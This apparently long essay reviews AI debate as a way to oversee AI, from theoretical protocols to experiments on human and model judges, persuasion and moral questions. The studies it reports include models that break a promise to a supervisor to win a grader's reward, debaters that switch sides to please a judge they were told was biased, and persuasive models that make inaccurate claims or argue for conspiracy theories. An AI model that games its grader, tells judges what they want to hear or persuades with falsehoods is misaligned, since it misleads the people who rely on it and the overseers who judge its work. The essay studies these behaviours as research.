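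In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 prover-estimator protocol, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low. They debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimate was, provided she got the direction right, and loses if she got it wrong.

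Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, all of them necessary, and both systems know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can say that each part is 90% likely to be true and that the argument as a whole fails. If Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gains nothing, so she no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from both systems.

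The protocol limits the arguments that honest provers can use. Suppose an argument has 1,000 parts, all of them true. Bob can falsely say that exactly one is wrong and rate each as 99.9% likely to be true. Alice knows that he is wrong about the conclusion, but his estimate for any single part is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so she gains almost nothing by challenging it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. If each part has at most a small probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is fairly small. For an argument that needs all of its 1,000 parts, *ρ* is 1,000. For the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works, when two thirds of them do, *ρ* is only 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

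The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim she relies on. If she can't, or if no stable argument exists, she may lose even though her conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because a dishonest prover still can't expect to gain, at least on average over many questions, as long as Bob can use somewhat more computing power than Alice. Their main theorem originally defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error.

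*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) achieves more with simpler rules. Bob can either win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or pick one of her smaller claims to debate. Suppose she says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she cites must then fail to support it, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her by picking one at random, and about a 99% chance if he can do so sixteen times. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single error would undo her majority. Bob would have to check all 50, so he can object that her argument is too sensitive. Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy on each question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on these problems if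 it treats human judgment as a black box that only returns answers.

### Advocates in economics

Economists have asked a similar question about lobbyists, sellers and lawyers. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts model a decision maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. These people can withhold information but can't lie, because the decision maker can verify whatever they report. A sophisticated buyer may need to hear only from a single seller. The buyer assumes that anything the seller leaves out is bad news, so the seller does better to disclose it unless it is as bad as the buyer fears. A naive buyer doesn't reason like this, but competition between interested parties can make up for it if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because one party will want to reveal what another hides.

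Later models explain why it can help to have opposing debaters who answer each other. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole consider how to reward people for finding evidence when the reward can depend only on the final decision. An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides may not change the decision, and so earn no more than one who found nothing. Paying two advocates to search for evidence on opposite sides avoids this problem. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein study a listener who has time for only a few arguments. They find that the listener does best when the debaters speak in turn and the force of a reply depends on which argument it answers.

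In these models, competition helps because the evidence is real and the decision maker can recognise it, so it can't help if there is nothing to check. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of a coin that both debaters have seen and the judge has not. When the coin is tails, a liar can say anything that an honest debater could say if it were heads, so the judge learns nothing from the debate, however clever the debaters are.

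### A debate about farmed fish

Suppose Alice argues that it is wrong to buy factory-farmed fish and Bob argues that it isn't. If Bob says that fish don't feel pain, Alice can cite a study in which painkillers reduced the signs of pain. If Bob replies that the drug had no effect in that study, the judge can read the study to check. Similarly, if Bob says that Alice's principles contradict each other, the debate can narrow to two statements, and the judge can check whether both could be true.

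Even the factual debate may be hard to settle. Whether fish are conscious depends on many pieces of evidence, and a debate that narrows to one of them can't easily show how much they support together. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater should summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They think this works when the considerations simply add up, but they are unsure about other cases. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. In a post of the same name, they say that debate may fail on such tasks because there is no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence. For example, studies of fish that share a method could all be wrong for the same reason.

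Suppose Bob grants that fish feel pain but takes Carl Cohen's side on how much it counts, while Alice takes Norcross's. Debate can narrow this dispute too, to whether an individual's kind affects how much its pain counts. But the judge has no study to check on that question and can only rely on their own moral judgment. Norcross would therefore pick Alice as the winner, and Cohen would pick Bob.

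The complexity result doesn't remove this difficulty, because it holds for any judge who can decide quickly, including a bad one. The "right answer" in the theorem is whatever follows from the judge's verdicts on all possible debates. With the Texan as judge, perfect debaters would reveal what follows from the Texan's standards.

The truth also has less of an advantage in a debate about values. The liar in the photograph game struggles because the picture is fixed and the judge eventually sees part of it. The closest equivalent to the picture here is the judge's other moral convictions. Alice can win by showing that Bob's principle would excuse Fred, if the judge is sure that Fred acts wrongly. So the debate tests whether a moral view fits the judge's considered judgments, as reflective equilibrium does, but with two able debaters looking for conflicts. If those judgments are mistaken, the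 debater with the incorrect view can appeal to them just as effectively.

The prover-estimator protocol would also make some moral arguments hard to defend. A single morally relevant difference between Fred and people who knowingly buy factory-farmed meat would refute Norcross. If critics have proposed twenty differences and each has an independent 5% chance of being relevant, the chance that at least one is relevant is 64%. His claim that there is no such difference is therefore unstable in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' sense, and an honest prover who relied on it might lose even if it were true.

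In one respect, an ideal AI debate would be a much better test than any debate between people. If Alice wins against a perfect opponent, she has an answer to every objection that Bob could have raised within the time limit, including those he didn't raise. Her view has survived something closer to the endless criticism that Wright's superassertibility requires. A constructivist might treat this as strong evidence that the view is correct, provided the judge is the right sort of person. A moral realist would also need a reason to think that the judge's convictions match the moral facts. Even an ideal debate shows only what this particular judge would accept after hearing the strongest arguments on both sides, and a debate between real, imperfect debaters may not show that.

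### Proposals for questions about values

In 2018, Irving and colleagues wrote that someone could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They asked whether arguments would move people away from mistaken initial moral sentiments. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased and measuring whether two or three steps of debate reduce or increase the bias.

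Irving and Askell want AI systems to identify what people consider good, rather than what is good in some objective sense that people might not recognise. They say that it is disputed whether such a sense exists, and that nobody can yet use it to train a system. But they don't want to rely on people's first answers, because these reflect prejudice, ignorance and haste. The target could instead be the answer a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and no prejudice. They call this reflective equilibrium and treat debate as a way of approximating it, though they doubt that the idea is well defined for real people.

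Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. A judge who gives up a prejudice once somebody points it out could end up with better views than they would have reached alone. But if the judge enjoys hearing the prejudice confirmed, debaters win by confirming it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate improves the judgments of people above some threshold of ability and worsens those of people below it, but they call this only an intuition and don't know which side of the threshold most people are on.

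They also propose an experiment that requires knowing only part of the right moral answer. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had sent employers about 5,000 fictitious résumés and found that applicants with white-sounding names got more replies than otherwise identical applicants with African American-sounding names. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so researchers could test whether debate makes judges less sensitive to it. This would be useful evidence about a known prejudice. But the test relies on a moral judgment that is already widely shared, so it wouldn't show how debate performs on the moral status of fish.

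When people still disagree after reflection, Irving and Askell think a system should recognise the disagreement and choose an action that is reasonable on both views, or leave the matter to further human discussion. Waiting for that discussion is sensible when delay does little harm, but it is less neutral in the case of factory farming, which continues while people deliberate.

A later proposal, Irving's (2025) *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, allows for judges who make mistakes. Alice can win the debate only with an argument that would still hold if the judge were wrong about some small fraction of the questions. Commenting on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could estimate that fraction, since many of the questions have no true answers to compare with the judge's. This is the calibration problem that Cummins raised about moral intuitions. An error rate estimated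 from factual questions might be far too low for moral ones.

Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments, doubts in *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024) that getting debate to work would settle questions about values. He considers the argument that if debate makes a system truthful, one can simply ask it what one ought to do, and replies that nobody knows how to supervise answers to that question. People value different things, so which arguments are relevant depends on whom the debater is addressing. What people think they want may also differ from what they would want on reflection, and nobody can get ratings from the ideal version of a person.

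Michael suggests studying this directly by having a person say what they want, reflect on it with the help of an AI system, and then revise their statement. The process would have succeeded if the person judged that they had been mistaken before and now understood their own values better. Michael admits that a system could manipulate someone into thinking so, and wants researchers to work out when such a judgment can be trusted. The Swedish experiments on choice blindness suggest that this may be hard, since people in them moved towards opinions they had been tricked into defending.

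## Persuasion and accuracy in debates with known answers

Researchers can measure the likelihood ratio for debates about questions whose answers they already know, though nobody can measure it for moral debates. They hide the answers from the judge and count how often the correct side wins. If the correct answer beats an incorrect one in 75% of debates, for example, the ratio is 75 ÷ 25 = 3.

Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes a small test that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018. Two programs argued over which digit a picture showed, taking turns revealing pixels to a weaker program that acted as judge. The judge named the right digit 89% of the time, compared with about 59% when it saw random pixels. However, the programs couldn't fake pixels the way a debater who uses words can make things up.

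### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In two studies from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading arguments for rival answers did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with language models as debaters. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one correct and one wrong but tempting. The judge, who had not read the story, saw three rounds of argument. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly.

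The main comparison was consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer, correct half the time, and nobody opposes it.

| Judge | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge who has read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |

With human judges, the correct answer won 88% of debates, which gives a likelihood ratio of 88 ÷ 12, or about 7.3. Someone who was 30% confident in an answer would become about 76% confident after it won, so the debates were fairly severe tests. The ratio for consultancy was about 3.5, which would raise the same person's confidence to 60%.

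*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, says the improvement over judges who saw only the question suggests a "strict truth advantage". That seems too strong, because those judges knew nothing about the story and almost any adviser who quoted it would have helped them. Consultancy is the fairer comparison because it shows the effect of adding an opponent, which raised accuracy by 10 percentage points for human judges and 22 for the model judge.

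Better evidence that the truth has an advantage in debate comes from making the debaters more persuasive. Khan and colleagues had models write up to 16 versions of each argument and used the one rated most persuasive by another model that, like the judge, had not read the story. The selection did not use the correct answers. Debaters improved more when defending the correct answer than the wrong one, so judges became more accurate. Consultants, who argue without an opponent, improved more when defending the wrong answer, so judges became less accurate.

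However, the models had already been trained in ways that tend to make them honest, and may have been unusually poor at defending falsehoods. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work as well with deceptive models. They also read every debate that a human judge got wrong, and found that the most common cause of error was a weak case for the correct answer, usually because the debater had picked poor quotations.

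Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds did not make their verdicts more accurate, but their confidence helped predict which verdicts were right. Keeping only verdicts in which the judge was at least 75% confident left about two thirds of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

### Judges with strong opinions

The judges in these debates had no reason to prefer one answer about a story to another, whereas people who judge arguments about meat usually have an opinion already, and often a stake in the answer. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with strong prior beliefs, either mainstream or sceptical. The judges assessed disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking either to one AI adviser or to two on opposite sides.

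Judges reached more accurate verdicts after a debate than after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. The improvement was 4–10% across the two subjects. On COVID-19 claims, it was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. The data suggest that the mainstream judges gained more because they had more room to improve, not because debate mostly helps people whose beliefs are already sound. They did somewhat worse than the sceptics with a single adviser, and the two groups were about equally accurate after a debate. However, the difference between the groups' improvements was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so it is uncertain whether debate helped one group more than the other.

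Human judges in the debates were right 70.1% of the time. If they were equally good at recognising true and false claims, a win had a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, enough to raise confidence in a claim from 30% to 50%. A win in the story debates was much stronger evidence, but the subjects and debaters also differed, so prior beliefs may not explain the gap.

Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges. A model playing a person with a given background and beliefs was right up to 78.5% of the time, against 69.8% for the same model without a role. The researchers told some debaters what the judge believed, so those debaters could try to win by appealing to the judge's beliefs. The judges were no less accurate (78.5%, against 77.3% when the debaters did not know). Irving and Askell had worried that debaters would win by confirming a judge's prejudices, but that did not happen in this test.

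One reason may be that the debaters relied mainly on conflicting evidence, and rarely on stories, rapport or appeals to empathy. A judge who is wrong about a vaccine can change their mind on learning of a trial they hadn't heard about, but someone who thinks a pig's pain counts for little may already know all the relevant facts.

### Judges who can see the answer but miss the mistake

In the story debates, the judge lacked information. In other cases, a judge has everything in front of them and still fails to notice what is wrong, as often happens with moral arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with programming problems and logic puzzles. They added mathematics in a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

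A strong model solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. Both then make further speeches, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the solver explains its solution without a critic.

The solutions were usually correct, so a judge could look accurate by accepting all of them. If 60.8% were correct, that judge would be right 60.8% of the time without detecting any mistakes. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. In this example, the judge who accepts everything would score 0.38.

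| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
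| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy in the first five rows and made no reliable difference in the other three. The five gains in ordinary accuracy ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. On code and logic, the gains came mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting more correct ones. The critic could point to an input on which a program failed, or to a square in a puzzle that the proposed rule got wrong.

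The result looks a little less impressive when compared with the column for the solution alone. Debate clearly improved on the judge's own reading of the solution in four of the eight rows. In the fifth row, debate beat consultancy, but the judge did just as well with no speeches. Listening to an unopposed advocate had made the judge less accurate, and adding a critic only reversed that loss.

Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did about as well as judges who also saw the rebuttals. On code and logic, in the pairings where debate helped, the two kinds of judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. Whether a solution survived these debates depended almost entirely on whether the critic had objected to it, although Irving and colleagues expected the defender's reply to matter too.

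The judges seem to have followed the critic even when it was wrong. In Elasky and colleagues' comparison of three pairs of models, the judges' recall (roughly, the share of cases they classified correctly) was between 0.78 and 0.90 when the critic was right, and between 0.47 and 0.56 when it was wrong. Part of the drop may reflect harder problems, since problems the critic gets wrong will often be hard for the judge too. Still, the researchers suspect that the judges were largely "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check the solution themselves.

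This is surprising because Elasky and colleagues had earlier found that the stronger judges did work through the problems. In the debates they reviewed, these judges had checked the solution in over 90% of their correct verdicts. Both findings can hold if a judge checks the solution but makes the same mistake as the critic. The critic and the judge always came from the same family of models, so they may well tend to miss the same errors. Pairing models from different developers would test this.

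The experiment also let the critic agree, unlike the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed. In a comment on the update, Julian Michael objected that this was "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, which he said researchers need to test if they want to supervise very capable systems. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and plan to test both.

When a well-informed critic can choose whether to object, its objection is itself evidence of a mistake, whereas if the critic has to object, the judge learns nothing from the objection until they examine it. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a second opinion from a stronger model is useful than that truth has an advantage in debates between committed opponents.

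### Persuasion without an opponent

Consultants in the story experiment became more misleading as they became more persuasive. Much larger studies have since examined AI systems that argue with a person without an opposing debater to answer them.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in Britain. The 707 issues had no answer key, but many of the models' supporting claims could be true or false. The researchers extracted 466,769 of these claims and used a model with web search to rate their accuracy, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

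The best way to persuade people was to give them a lot of information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values and personal stories did less well. But the instruction to focus on facts and evidence also made the information less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this instruction and 78% of the time under others.

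The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. In those conditions, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of these were inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about 0.9 across the study.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, which gives no reason to think that people prefer falsehoods. The number of claims affected how persuasive the model was, but their accuracy made little difference. People in a short conversation have no good way to check twenty statements, so a false statistic can persuade them about as well as a true one.

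*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) directly compared persuasion towards the truth with persuasion away from it. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories as false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguments for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference was not statistically significant.

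If an AI system can persuade people about equally well in either direction, its success in persuading someone is hardly evidence for its conclusion. People's opinions of the arguments were no better a guide to which side was right. They rated the case for the conspiracy theory stronger than the case against it (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5) and said it contained more that was new to them.

There was some sign of a truth advantage among people who changed their minds a great deal. The model moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, which usually meant arguing for the truth, but only 7% when it argued for one.

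In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This cut the average effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory to 4.6 points and left the effect of arguing against one about the same, at 11 points. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it argued for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, although few of its claims were false. It could mention suspicious facts, leave out the context that explained them, and let the reader draw the wrong conclusion.

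A judge who checks every statement and finds it true can still accept a false conclusion if context is missing, but an opponent could help by supplying it. After the conversations, a second AI corrected the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had begun. But this wasn't a fair contest, because the researchers had told participants that the first AI had misled them, and it had no chance to reply.

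The most recent experiment used four newer models with their normal safeguards and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead of promoting them, and lowered belief by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a system that favours the truth in conversation, but people's ability to judge arguments was not enough by itself to produce that result.

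### What debaters learn from winning

Hackenburg and colleagues found that optimising models for persuasion tended to lower their accuracy. Training a system to win debates could have the same effect, depending on what judges respond to.

In *This House Debates AI* (2026), Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues entered a 2024 model, Llama 3.1 405B, in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the speakers were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on evidence, originality and persuasiveness. Its better presentation did not bring it many extra wins, which suggests that the raters were not judging on style alone.

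The raters' own opinions tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won, human or machine. These debates had no answer key, so nobody knows whether the raters moved towards the truth. If the better debater wins regardless of which side is right, the audience will end up agreeing with that debater even when they are wrong.

A good debater may have a poor grasp of the argument. In de Wynter and Yuan's *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026), models debated informally with people and changed the minds of both participants and audiences. Yet when the researchers tested the models on the same debates, they failed to show that they understood how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises. This is a problem for the theory behind AI debate, which assumes that a capable opponent will attack the weakest part of a case. A model that can't tell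 which part is weakest might win by attacking one that merely sounds weak. However, people who suspected they were dealing with an AI were more critical of its arguments.

Training can also teach a system to aim for its grader's approval instead of what its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. In this kind of training run, an automatic grader scores the model's work, and high scores reinforce whatever produced them.

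The researchers further trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it had learned about the grader.

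This experiment tested a lone model rather than a debate, and a debater's opponent has a reason to expose dishonesty that a grader may miss. Still, the result fits Irving and colleagues' view that a debater will learn to be honest only if honesty wins. Quanta Magazine reports a more encouraging result from Michael's group, which found in 2024 that training models to win debates made non-expert judges better at recognising the truth. If so, honesty tended to win with those judges and questions.

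### When debate helped

The experiments in which debate improved accuracy shared some features, including claims that the judge could check. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story in which that answer was right. The judge, who had not read the real story, could not have detected the invention.

A 2024 Google DeepMind study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and questions about images. Quanta Magazine reports that debate increased accuracy in all of them. Elasky and colleagues describe the gains as weak or absent when the judge could already see all the relevant information. The two accounts may use different comparisons, but debate seems to help most when a debater can show the judge something new that the judge can confirm.

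The judge also has to be able to use what the debaters provide. Khan and colleagues found that stronger judges were more accurate whether the debaters were good or bad. The weakest judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments gained nothing from a critic. They tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of testing it, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did test it. Kenton told Quanta Magazine that irrelevant details, such as which debater spoke last, can sway language models. To deal with this, Khan and colleagues had model judges assess each debate twice, once in each speaking order.

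Finally, the opponent must know something that the judge doesn't. Elasky and colleagues found that debate on code and logic problems helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. A critic no better than the judge didn't help, even if it could check solutions much more reliably than it could produce them. But too large a gap in ability may also be a problem. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work Elasky and colleagues summarise, compared debate with three other ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often for a given difference in ability, but all four methods worked less well as that difference grew.

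The factual parts of the argument about farmed fish could meet all of these conditions. But when the debaters disagree about how much a fish's pain counts, it is much less clear what the opponent could know that the judge does not. Geoffrey Irving raised this point about debate in general when he asked Quanta Magazine, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking, before relying on debate, whether the critic outperforms the judge on the relevant kind of question. For programming problems, this means testing both models on solutions already known to be right or wrong. The same check on evaluative questions faces Cummins's calibration problem.

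## AI debates and argument contests on moral questions

In AI debates on moral questions, researchers measure things that don't require an answer key:

| What researchers measure | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|
| How often a debater wins | Whether it won because its view is correct, because it argued well or because the judge already agreed |
| How often the winner was defending its own belief | Whether that belief is correct |
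| Whether verdicts stay the same when the wording or the order of the options changes | Whether the verdicts are correct, since a model can be consistently wrong |
| Whether verdicts fit cases on which nearly everyone agrees | Whether the model is equally reliable on disputed cases |

A bad score can be more informative than a good one. If a model's verdict on buying factory-farmed fish changes from "wrong" to "fine" when the two options swap places, at least one of those verdicts is mistaken, assuming the question has an answer.

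### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, started with 300 subjective questions. Most were moral, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They put each question five times to four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They treated a model's most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer. A "belief" here means a stable answer, which Carro and colleagues admit is a fairly weak measure.

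The models then debated each other in pairs, with three turns each and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. In simultaneous debates, neither debater saw the other's argument until the round was over. Each model argued both sides of every question, and the judge read the arguments in both orders. In sequential debates, the second debater could respond to the first. The models also took part in consultancies, in which the judge asked questions.

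In experiments by Carro and colleagues, one model chose which side to defend before each sequential debate or consultancy. The researchers described the judge to it as likely to reject its belief. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might be told that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilante justice. This description was false, since the real judge had instructions to be objective. All four models abandoned their own side much more often than when they had no description of the judge. Mill thought that people should hear an opinion from someone who actually believes it. AI debaters that can choose their side may not meet this condition, because they tend to choose the side the judge seems likely to favor.

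Speaking second helped in every pairing except o3 against Gemini. The second speaker gets an extra chance to reply and has the last word, neither of which bears on whether its answer is right. Skill also mattered, since o3 beat each of the other models in simultaneous debates, with win rates from 61% to 80%, even though both models in each pairing had defended both answers.

All four models won more often when they defended what they believed. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides of a question, it tended to rate the one against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

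### Whether the debater's belief made the difference

Carro and colleagues think the main finding supports the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They define lying as defending something one does not believe, whether or not it is true. By this definition, an abolitionist who argues for slavery as an exercise is lying, but someone who defends slavery sincerely is not. If sincerity helps debaters win, it helps sincere defenders of slavery as much as sincere abolitionists. Sincerity would favour correct moral views only if the debaters' beliefs were mostly correct.

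The debaters' sincerity was probably not what helped them, either. On a typical question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of debates, whichever models defended it. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial part, but they did not measure those beliefs. The four debaters also seem to have agreed on most questions. When the researchers grouped the questions by the moral rules in conflict, the models consistently favoured the same rules, for instance putting obedience to the law above keeping a promise. Some questions were easy, such as whether a judge should take a bribe or a personal trainer should invent qualifications.

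Suppose all four debaters and Haiku think the judge in the story should refuse the bribe. If Haiku sides with this view in 85% of debates, each debater will win 85% of the time when defending its belief and 15% of the time when arguing against it, even if it argues both sides equally well.

The experiment does not rule this out. Making every model argue both sides works well for comparing models, because no model gets the easier side more often than another, but it does not work for comparing a model's record when arguing for its own belief with its record when arguing against it, because the side it believes may be the easier one every time. Reversing the order of the arguments removes only the effect of order.

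A better test would use questions on which two debating models disagree, and check whether a view does better when the model defending it believes it. Researchers would also need to ask the judge for its opinion before the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest measuring judges' beliefs in future work.

The judge's beliefs might also explain why the models lost more often with arguments that seemed better. Haiku may have given the conclusion more weight than GPT-5-chat did, which had instructions to rate clarity and evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest instead that lying takes effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt that findings about human liars apply to AI systems.

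### Judges who take sides when people are divided

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that AI judges bring their own opinions to a debate. It used about 900 questions that people disagree on or that nobody can yet answer, including moral dilemmas, cultural norms, political controversies and matters of taste. Five models, including Haiku, answered the questions directly, compared pairs of opposing answers, and judged debates between two copies of themselves. The models were always allowed to give a neutral verdict.

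The models were often neutral when they answered directly, but they usually picked a side when they acted as judges. On moral dilemmas, the share of neutral verdicts was 34 to 69 percentage points lower when they compared two answers than when they answered directly, and 3 to 67 points lower when they judged a debate, depending on the model. So a model that gives users a neutral answer to a moral question may still consistently favor one side as a judge.

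Radharapu and colleagues then had each model judge debates between copies of each of the others. Haiku called 8–11% of the debates a tie, whichever model was debating, while a small Llama model called 62–65% a tie. Whether a debate ended in a tie depended almost entirely on the judge. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges stick to their initial stance regardless of the debaters. This conclusion goes a little too far, because a judge could call the same number of ties and still choose different winners, but it fits what Carro and colleagues found with Haiku as their judge.

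The judges often favoured saving more lives in moral dilemmas and tended to support vegetarianism for health and environmental reasons. Norcross would start a debate about factory farming at an advantage with such a judge, for reasons unrelated to what he says about animal suffering.

A neutral judge can still be wrong. Americans were deeply divided over slavery in 1845, but a judge who declared a tie between Fuller and Wayland would have been mistaken. Radharapu and colleagues accept that developers may sometimes want a model to take a stand on a question that divides people. Their results show that AI judges do not reproduce human disagreement, but they do not show which of the judges' opinions are mistaken.

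### Models that talk until they agree

In some experiments there is no judge, and the models discuss a case until they agree or reach a set number of rounds. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts were the ones that had most divided human commenters. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed each post for up to four rounds, and could blame the author, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

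When two models gave their verdicts at the same time, GPT-4.1 rarely revised its first verdict. It did so on 3.1% of posts against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while Claude revised 28.2% of its verdicts against GPT-4.1 and Gemini revised 41.2%. From these debates alone, one might conclude that GPT-4.1 had the most defensible views, or that it was the most stubborn.

When the models took turns, the results fit neither conclusion, because agreement depended on which model spoke first. The two agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of the posts when Claude spoke first, but on only about 40% when GPT-4.1 did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each earlier verdict in the same round multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would give that verdict by about nine. Earlier verdicts had almost no effect on Claude.

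When all three models took turns, they reached a consensus on almost every post, even though people had found these cases especially divisive. The speaking order also affected what they agreed on. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of the discussions cleared the post's author of blame, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Much like the junior critics who defer to a famous professor, models that agree after hearing each other in turn add little to the opinion of whoever spoke first.

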